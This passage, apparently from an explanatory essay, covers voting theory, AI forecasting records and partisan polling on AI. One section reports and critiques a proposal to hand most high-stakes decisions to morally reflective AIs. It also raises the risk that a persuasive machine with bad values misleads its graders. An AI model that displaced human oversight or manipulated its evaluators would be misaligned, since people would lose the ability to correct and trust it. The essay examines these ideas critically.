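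Misleading evidence can do similar damage even when voters think for themselves. Suppose the public evidence is helpful on two-thirds of questions, where each voter is right 65% of the time, and misleading on the other third, where each is right only 35% of the time. Voters are still right 55% of the time overall. But the majority is almost always right on the first group of questions and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right about 67% of the time, and adding more voters would not improve this. A ruler who controlled the evidence could choose which questions voters were misled about.

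Whether this applies to values depends on what would make a vote correct. If there is a moral truth about the space vote, the theorem applies, but nobody knows whether voters are more likely to be right than wrong. A few centuries ago, voters in most electorates were probably more likely to be wrong about slavery or votes for women, and a larger electorate would have made the wrong result even more likely.

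If the correct answer is whatever would suit most voters, democracy does better. Suppose equal shares would benefit 60% of voters, and each voter has a 55% chance of recognizing their own interest. Equal shares then gets votes from about 55% of the people it suits and 45% of the rest, or 33% + 18% = 51% of the total. With millions of people voting independently, equal shares is almost certain to win. The political scientist Nicholas Miller made this kind of argument in 1986. It shows that voting can reveal what suits the voters, but not whether they are right to ignore everyone who will be born later.

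### How well the forecasters did

Experts can most easily prove themselves on facts about future technology. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared about eighteen months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

| Group | How they did | Example |
|---|---|---|
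| Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events | Among the most badly wrong, and too slow | Expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but they reached $100 billion by July |
| General public | Also among the most badly wrong, and too slow | Below Todd's own estimate for a coding benchmark, which AI more than doubled a year early |
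| AI researchers and other experts | Better, but still too slow | The median researcher in a 2024 survey expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem in about 2054, but AI had solved hundreds of important ones by October 2026 |
| Leaders of AI companies | Slightly too fast | What they expected within six months mostly took six to 18 |

Todd was more optimistic than most forecasters but still too cautious. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027, and now calls that estimate "woefully off". A 7% forecast of something that happens has a Brier score of (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86, though a single miss isn't enough to show that someone is a bad forecaster.

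The superforecasters' result is the most relevant one for choosing experts. Superforecasters had earned their reputation by predicting wars, elections and other world events, but that skill didn't carry over to AI. If someone's record on one kind of fact is a poor guide to their judgment about another, it should be an even poorer guide to their judgment about which goals are worth pursuing.

The company leaders' success also warrants some caution. They profit when people expect rapid progress, so they might well have made the same predictions if progress had been slow. Most of these questions also depended on a single trend, so someone who guessed right about that trend would look right about nearly everything.

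People can also understand a technology well and still get its timing wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* looks back at Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which correctly identified growing computing power as the main driver of AI progress. But Cotra's central estimate put AGI in the 2050s, which now looks about twenty years too late.

Predicting what AI can do is also different from predicting how it will affect society. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who forecast rapid improvement were right, but asks where the economic growth and lost jobs are. Todd agrees that AI has had no large effects on employment or GDP so far, which is what most forecasters expected. A company leader may therefore be credible about next year's models but have no special knowledge of how to govern a world that contains them, or of what such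 a world should be for.

### A superintelligence as the expert

If there are no reliable human experts on what to value, people might build an AI that is one. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks they could become more virtuous than people, because developers can train them for virtue, while human evolution had no such goal. They could also be more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up if technology transforms the world within months.

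The argument depends on how bad a moral mistake could be. Imagine one future with a trillion people whose lives are barely good, each with a welfare of 1, and another with 10 billion people, each with a welfare of 50. If we add up everyone's welfare, the first future is better, by 1 trillion to 500 billion. On a rival theory, the value of a new life is its welfare minus some threshold, so a life below the threshold makes the total worse. If the threshold is 10, the first future scores −9 trillion and the second scores 400 billion. Whoever picks the wrong theory could waste nearly everything or do enormous harm.

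Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a compromise among reasonable moral theories would achieve less than 10% of what the correct theory could, and that a future nobody steers would achieve less than 10% of that, making it worth less than 1% of the best future. People would be unlikely to do much better by asking AIs for advice and making the decisions themselves, because they often ignore moral arguments that are hard to live by, as the ethicists who ate meat did in a small way.

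The essay sets demanding conditions for a handoff to AIs. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are aligned. They should be excellent at philosophy, willing to revise their values for good reasons, and, unlike current models, stable in their preferences. They should also have proved themselves on smaller decisions, such as how to run a company. People could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources while AIs decided what to do with the rest. If the handoff happened early, people should have a legal way to take back control.

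Giving wise AIs authority over values might not be undemocratic, because digital minds could vastly outnumber people. If digital minds have interests of their own, it would be hard to justify denying them political rights, and once they had votes they could outvote humans in every election. On this view, keeping humans in charge would disenfranchise most of the population. But the argument assumes that digital minds matter morally, and that is one of the disputed questions about ends that the wise AIs are supposed to settle.

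Bentham's Bulldog compares a human veto over a wiser AI to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. The comparison works for facts and for some questions about means. But even a beginner can see that Carlsen wins, because both players agree on what checkmate is. A beginner who cared more about playing beautifully than about winning would have good reason to want a veto.

Several readers of the essay on Forethought's newsletter thought capture was a more serious danger than bad philosophy, because whoever could rewrite the AIs' values would control every institution the AIs ran. The reply in the comments was that AIs under a company's or a state's control wouldn't count as virtuous, so the proposal doesn't cover them. That keeps the proposal consistent, but before handing over power, voters would have to know that nobody could rewrite the AIs' values.

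Another objection is that some decisions ought to come from a person even if a machine would make the same ones. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues this about judges, doctors and citizens, who already have obligations to the people their decisions affect. A judge who lets a machine choose a sentence fails to take responsibility for what happens to the prisoner, and this degrades the dignity of both. By the same argument, citizens in the space vote who let a machine decide what to leave their descendants would be avoiding a responsibility to them, even if the machine chose well. But if the machine's choice were much better, their descendants might reasonably prefer it.

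Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, doubts in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* that anyone needs to build an AI they would trust as dictator of the universe. He would rather build AIs that follow instructions, don't go rogue and help civilization become wiser. People make philosophical mistakes all the time, and most do harm only until someone corrects them. Only mistakes that become permanent could ruin the future. This gives a singleton a strong reason to delay irreversible decisions and a weaker reason to put a human or AI philosopher in charge.

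### Checking a machine's moral claims

AI has become very good at mathematics partly because people and computers can check proofs, and philosophy has no equivalent to proof checking. Carlsmith points out that ethics never provides the kind of feedback that other subjects eventually do. People can watch where moral opinion settles, but they can't tell from this whether it settled in the right place.

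In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of around 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. The essay rates current models as worse than philosophy PhD students but better than most undergraduates, and suggests several ways to improve on them and check the results.

One approach starts with human philosophers grading AIs on how well they reason, without marking them down for unpopular conclusions. This should produce AIs somewhat better at philosophy than the graders, because good philosophy is easier to recognize than to write. Those AIs then grade the next generation, and so on.

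The ladder has to work at every step. If each round has a 95% chance of rewarding better reasoning and not just more persuasive reasoning, ten rounds will all succeed only about 60% of the time. A reader on Forethought's newsletter questioned whether recognizing good philosophy is easier than doing it. The human philosophers at the bottom of the ladder are also the people whose endorsement of principles depended on the order of the examples. Graders could reduce that problem by reading arguments in random order and comparing notes, but they could only correct for biases they knew about.

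Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests another method. Developers would train many AIs to reason in different ways, for example by giving more weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would test which did best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts and mathematics, and then ask those AIs about ethics, treating their track record as indirect evidence of how well they judge values.

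Judging an AI's moral views by its record on other subjects is probably the best of the proposals, since people can measure that record. But superforecasters' trouble with AI shows how poorly a good record can transfer, even between factual subjects. An AI could also reason perfectly from moral starting points that nobody would accept. A reader suggested checking whether the AIs' basic rules of reasoning seem plausible in themselves, and Bentham's Bulldog was open to adding moral questions on which people are already confident. Those questions would identify an AI that approved of torture for fun, but they couldn't show whether an AI was right where people disagree.

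Another check is whether different AIs agree. Suppose three models each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and all three are wrong 0.8% of the time, so when they agree they are right about 98% of the time. If their shared training text instead leads all three to the wrong answer on one question in ten, and their errors are independent on the rest, they are right only about 81% of the time when they agree. Today's leading models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be.

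All these methods have trouble with strange conclusions. Graders who reject anything that seems weird may end up with a machine that repeats what people already think, and an interview published by Forethought raised the possibility that this could lock in something mediocre. But if graders accept weird conclusions whenever the arguments look good, a clever machine with bad values could persuade them of almost anything.

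Carlsmith thinks part of ethics may have no objectively correct answer. People would then want an AI that extends their values in the way they would endorse, much as they might want a child to carry on a tradition. A sufficiently advanced AI would know how to do this, and the harder task would be making sure that it did. On this view, an expert on ends is an expert on particular people, and those people have some authority over whether the expert has understood them. They could still get this wrong, because they might approve or reject the same plan depending on how it is described, and an AI might be able to predict which description they would approve.

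People can check some moral advice without trusting the adviser. For example, an AI might show a voter that their support for equal shares conflicts with their belief that parents shouldn't spend everything and leave their children nothing. The voter could confirm the conflict by thinking about it, just as people can follow proofs they could never have found. But the voter would still have to decide which belief to give up, and the AI could influence that decision by choosing which example to mention first.

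## How disputes about the long-term future relate to left and right

If nobody can prove which values are right, the people living under a singleton will have to choose among them. Democracies usually make such choices through parties of the left and right. Those parties could also settle choices about the far future if people's views on taxes and immigration predicted how they would want to use the stars. If those views predict very little, voting in elections could leave people with no say on the questions that matter most after a singleton forms.

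The terms "left" and "right" date from the French Revolution, when radicals and conservatives sat on opposite sides of the assembly. In *A New Political Compass*, the political scientist Dan Zimmer says the left believes that people can build much fairer and more rational societies, while the right accepts some inequality and irrationality because people are frail. Both sides treat human nature as more or less fixed, so a technology that could change it might lead to disputes that neither side has prepared for.

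### Up and down

In his 1973 manifesto, *Up-Wingers*, the futurist F. M. Esfandiary (also known as FM-2030) argued that left and right differ only over how to make the best of the human condition. A socialist and a conservative may argue about who should pay for nursing homes, for example, but both assume that people will grow old. "Up-wingers" want to end aging, settle space and accept no limit as permanent. Esfandiary called everyone else "down", including revolutionary socialists.

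*The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes 2002) describes the three main parts of FM-2030's program. Machines would do the work, a world government would replace nations, and citizens would vote on policy electronically instead of electing representatives. FM-2030 therefore wanted voters to instruct something like a singleton directly. Few nationalists would accept this program, and Hughes counts him among the first left-wing futurists of recent times, so it was not really beyond left and right.

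Other writers have defined the new political division differently. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Virginia Postrel divided people into those who welcome open-ended change and those who want to stop it or control where it leads. A left-wing planner and a right-wing traditionalist could both belong to the second group. In *The Proactionary Imperative* (2014), Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska proposed rotating the political axis by ninety degrees. Right-wing libertarians and left-wing technocrats would be at the top because both would take large risks for progress. Religious traditionalists and environmentalists, who would put caution first, would be at the bottom.

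Zimmer's own version is narrower, because it covers only people who have shifted their loyalty from humanity to life as a whole, which leaves out most voters. His up-wingers think of life as information processing that should expand across the universe, while his down-wingers think of it as a web of living systems that people should keep in balance. He thinks this dispute divides both the left and Donald Trump's movement.

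Yudkowsky's CEV is a plan for a machine that acts on what people would want if they knew more. He remarked that its starting procedure would not mention Democrats or Republicans. That would keep programmers from writing a party's platform into the machine. But if people's party loyalties reflect values they would keep after learning more, the machine would find those values in their minds.

People who agree about technology may agree about little else, which is a problem for all these schemes. In *Transcending left and right?* (2018), on the blog dw2, the futurist David Wood accepts that whether to embrace enhancement is a more important question than left against right, but he lists what still divides up-wingers. Some trust markets, distrust politicians and want lower taxes, while others trust welfare states, distrust corporations and want more equality. This left-right division would determine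 who benefited from the technology.

Left and right could also fail as a guide if people's values stayed the same but the facts changed. An essay on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics imagines a future in which automation pushes most people's wages below what they need to survive. Someone who favors small government because it makes people prosperous would then have reason to support a large one. In another scenario, advertising becomes so effective that it can force people to buy or vote, and defenders of free thought have to support censorship. The essay advises keeping values and being ready to abandon policies. One reader replied that values might not survive such changes either, since someone who treats freedom of inquiry as sacred would have to reconsider if one experiment could kill everybody.

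### Why Hughes changed his mind

Hughes has argued both that the future will scramble left and right and that it won't. In *Democratic Transhumanism 2.0* (2002), he described twentieth-century politics as having an economic and a cultural axis, and predicted that biotechnology would add a third, running from transhumanists to "bio-Luddites".

Hughes had some evidence. The campaigner Jeremy Rifkin had persuaded more than a hundred bioethicists and progressive activists to sign a petition that implicitly endorsed a Republican-backed bill to criminalize research using embryos. Many of them hadn't realized what they were endorsing. Hughes thought only intellectuals and activists had chosen sides so far and mass parties would come later, as had happened with socialism after 1864, when Marx helped found the International Workingmen's Association.

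By 2020 Hughes had given up the third axis, for reasons he gives in *Technopolitics is Not Beyond Left and Right After All*. The 2008 recession made inequality central to politics again. Disputes about climate change and stem cells became more prominent and joined the existing culture war, with the left defending scientists and the right distrusting them. The populist right that rose in 2016 was more hostile to experts, and during the Covid pandemic even wearing a mask became partisan.

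Education links these reasons. In one 2016 survey, 53% of American graduates thought technology had increased their opportunities at work, compared with about a third of people without a degree. Graduates also tend to be more liberal about religion, sex and race. If education makes people both culturally liberal and optimistic about technology, then people's cultural views predict much of what they think about technology, and a separate axis for technology adds little.

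His two positions conflict less than they seem to, because he still thinks the third axis describes disagreements among intellectuals. He just no longer predicts that voters will follow them. This is a good reason to doubt that books about the far future show how the public would divide over it. It also suggests that a new issue can cut across parties only until it becomes important enough for them to fight over.

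But most of his evidence concerns issues on which American parties had taken sides by 2020. It can't show which side each party would take on a new question, or whether its voters would agree with one another.

### Technology as an escape from politics

Alexander Thomas has a different objection to up-wing thinking. In *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, he argues that it treats technology as a way out of political conflict. If enough intelligence will solve every problem, people seem to have no need to argue about who should own it. Thomas replies that even calling something an "enhancement" depends on a view of what is better. For instance, a ruler might consider it an enhancement to make people more obedient, but those people might disagree.

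This part of the argument is strong, and Wood, who supports enhancement, makes a similar point. A singleton's ruler could cancel the space vote on the grounds that superintelligence will soon make everyone rich, but being rich wouldn't settle which of the two plans to follow.

Thomas also argues that up-wing ideas have helped the far right. His examples include the investor Peter Thiel, who has denied that freedom and democracy are compatible and sees technology as an alternative to politics. This is good evidence about some powerful people but weaker evidence about the ideas, since J. B. S. Haldane and J. D. Bernal, who anticipated much of transhumanism, were socialists, and Hughes is a social democrat. Zimmer thinks the technology magnates who backed Trump did so because he would not restrain them, and that they had not become conservatives. Thomas doesn't want up and down to replace left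 and right, because questions about power and equality would remain whichever way technology went.

### Six issues that could divide allies

The left often combines commitments to equality and personal freedom, while the right often combines commitments to tradition, national sovereignty and economic freedom. People who share a party today could disagree when a new issue brings these commitments into conflict.

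Suppose machines do nearly all the work and a few companies own the machines. Egalitarians would want to spread the income and libertarians would want to protect the owners' property, as in ordinary arguments about taxes. But trade unionists who want to save jobs would disagree with left-wing writers such as André Gorz, who wanted automation to free people from jobs. Conservatives who value the discipline of work might dislike a life of leisure even if the owners paid for it. Libertarians would also have to ask how much of the wealth the owners had earned. The novelist Damien Broderick argues that robots depend on everything earlier generations built, so a guaranteed income is an inheritance that society owes to all its children.

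A world government might end war and enforce equal rights everywhere, but nations would have to give up some sovereignty. Nationalists would mostly oppose it, but some who want their own country to win the AI race could end up supporting a singleton run by their country. On the left, people who want a stronger United Nations would disagree with those who expect rich countries to dominate any world state. Up-wingers also disagree. Hughes wanted the UN to have a standing army and the power to tax nations and corporations. His reviewer in *Reason*, who was just as keen on enhancement, pointed out that the UN had recently called for bans on some kinds of human cloning.

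Libertarians and religious conservatives would find it hard to stay together on altering human nature, because liberty favors letting adults change their own bodies and tradition favors leaving the species as it is. Some egalitarians would ban enhancements that only the rich could buy, while Hughes would pay for everyone's through national health insurance. Peter Singer has argued that evolved tendencies toward selfishness and hierarchy have defeated attempts to make society more equal, and Hughes reads him as wanting the left to modify those tendencies. An egalitarian who also values liberty would have to decide whether people born with a taste for equality had chosen it.

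Whether digital minds should have rights depends on what gives anyone rights. Hughes contrasts people who would protect any intelligent "person", human or not, with people who would protect only humans. Someone who supports abortion rights because an early embryo isn't conscious has a reason to protect a conscious machine. Someone who opposes abortion because every human life is sacred could consistently deny the machine any rights. Libertarians would have to choose between the machine's freedom and its owner's property rights. Egalitarians might want to free such machines but fear giving votes to beings that a company can copy. Fuller's position, as Thomas describes it, would offend both sides, because it would grant political rights to humans, animals and machines only if they could assert themselves against opposition.

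Population growth already divides religious conservatives who want bigger families from environmentalists who want fewer people. Bostrom has estimated that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies loses about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives, most of them as minds running on computers. A conservative who wants more babies may not want trillions of digital minds. A left-wing utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare might want them very much, and would then disagree with environmentalist allies. People who defend the freedom to have children would also have to decide whether it includes the freedom to copy oneself a million times.

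In the space vote, equal shares should appeal to egalitarians and the reserve to conservationists, though in many countries these two groups vote for the same parties. Some traditionalists could join the conservationists, since Edmund Burke described society as a partnership that includes people not yet born. Many libertarians would reject both plans and let settlers keep whatever they put to use. Nationalists might want their own country to claim the nearest star. The left would also disagree about whether to settle space at all. Hughes lists colonizing the solar system among the projects that could revive the left, while Thomas thinks billionaires' space plans extend colonialism and reflect the billionaires' wish to escape the damage they have done.

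These are predictions about which arguments people would find persuasive. Voters often take their party's position without working through the arguments, so party leaders could hold together coalitions that look as if they should break up.

### What American voters think about AI

Few pollsters ask about the far future, but many now ask about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of the 2,140 American adults surveyed said AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8% said too slowly. The table compares this poll's party split with figures from YouGov (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), a Politico poll described in The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), and a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress reported in Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*.

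| Poll | Sample | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| YouGov | Adults, May–June 2026 | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 66% |
| Politico | 2,064 adults, September 2026 | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% |
| Politico | Same | The risk that AI will destroy humanity is at least moderate | 72% | 61% |
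| Politico | Same | Pause AI development to reduce the risks | 58% | 44% |
| Demand Progress | 2,257 likely voters, published December 2025 | Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | 81% | 74% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 adults, February–March 2026 | AI will make government more effective over the next ten years | 17% | 32% |

Politico's columns show people's 2024 presidential vote, not which party they belong to. Demand Progress also campaigns for AI regulation, so its poll deserves more caution than the others.

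The gap between the parties on the speed of AI was 5 points in early summer and 22 points in September. Republicans may have moved toward Trump's position, which is to oppose slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage. But different organizations ran the two polls and worded the questions differently, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are, which is the opposite of what Hughes's 2020 argument would suggest. He expected optimism about technology to go with the educated, culturally liberal side of politics. His argument about trust fits the evidence better. A University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026) report found that AI was not a polarized issue, although the parties still differed over whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind. So AI may yet become part of the existing partisan dispute, but each party's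 position could depend more on who is president, or on which companies support him, than on any settled view of technology.

Many voters don't see much difference between the parties on AI regulation. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, 24% answered "about the same" on AI regulation, the highest share for any area. Rules of some kind have broad support, with 86% of Americans supporting independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

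Voters agree much less about who should write those rules. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favored a careful approach, but 28% wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26% chose state governments, 24% chose Congress and 11% chose the president. Someone who wants caution and trusts companies to provide it would give voters very little authority.

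AP-NORC did not ask whether AI systems should have rights, so its results don't show whether Democrats and Republicans would divide over digital minds. Voters in either party could still change their views on that question a great deal once their leaders took a position.

### Agreeing to slow down

Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon both headlined the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Sanders complained that a handful of very rich people were making decisions about AI without the public. Bannon had earlier warned that technology leaders regard ordinary people as "digital serfs". Both distrust the people building AI, but Sanders is a socialist and Bannon a nationalist, so they would probably disagree about what to do with the wealth AI produced.

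A majority for slowing down could therefore break up after it won. In an invented example, a pause passes by 64% to 36%. The 64% is made up of 25% who want the public to take ownership of the machines first, 21% who never want machines to replace people, and 18% who want only enough time to make AI safe. When the safety work is done, the 18% join the 36% who opposed the pause, and the original plan goes ahead by 54% to 46%, leaving the other two groups with only a delay.

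AP-NORC's questions about priorities come closer to measuring what people want AI for. Similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, protect workers and promote innovation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), Republicans put more weight on economic growth and competition with China, and Democrats put more on the environment. Even the agreement on human control leaves open which humans would have it, since a singleton under a president, a company's board or a world electorate would satisfy most wordings of the question.

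### What parties can offer voters

If each of the six issues had only two possible answers, there would be 64 (2<sup>6</sup>) possible combinations of views, and two parties could offer at most two of them. Ordinary politics has the same limit, but its parties have had generations to learn which combinations people want. Voters who choose badly in an ordinary election also get another chance a few years later, whereas they might vote only once on a singleton's charter.

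Parties also have little reason to offer a choice about the far future while voters rank it so low. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A candidate could lose more votes by taking an unpopular position on taxes than by ignoring this threat. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party would handle it better.

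Voters could avoid the parties' bundles by deciding each issue in a separate referendum. They could then choose the reserve and reject rights for digital minds even if no party offered that combination. But separate votes can produce policies that work badly together. For example, voters might give every digital mind an equal share of the stars and refuse to limit how many digital minds anyone may create. The first person to create enough of them could then claim nearly all the stars.

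Coalitions can also re-form. Zimmer wants to unite moderates from all four directions because he fears that the extremes of up and down leave little room for flesh-and-blood people. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter limits on AI, so candidates already have some reason to respond. If politicians compete for those votes, they may have to explain what they want the limits to achieve, and voters could then choose sides based on those answers.

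New parties have usually taken much longer to win power than an intelligence explosion might allow. British socialists founded the Fabian Society in 1884. It helped create the Labour Party, which first formed a government in 1924. If AI produced a singleton within a few years, people would probably have to vote on its charter through parties that had formed around other issues. They would have time to organize around the new disagreements only if the charter let later voters reopen the first voters' decisions.
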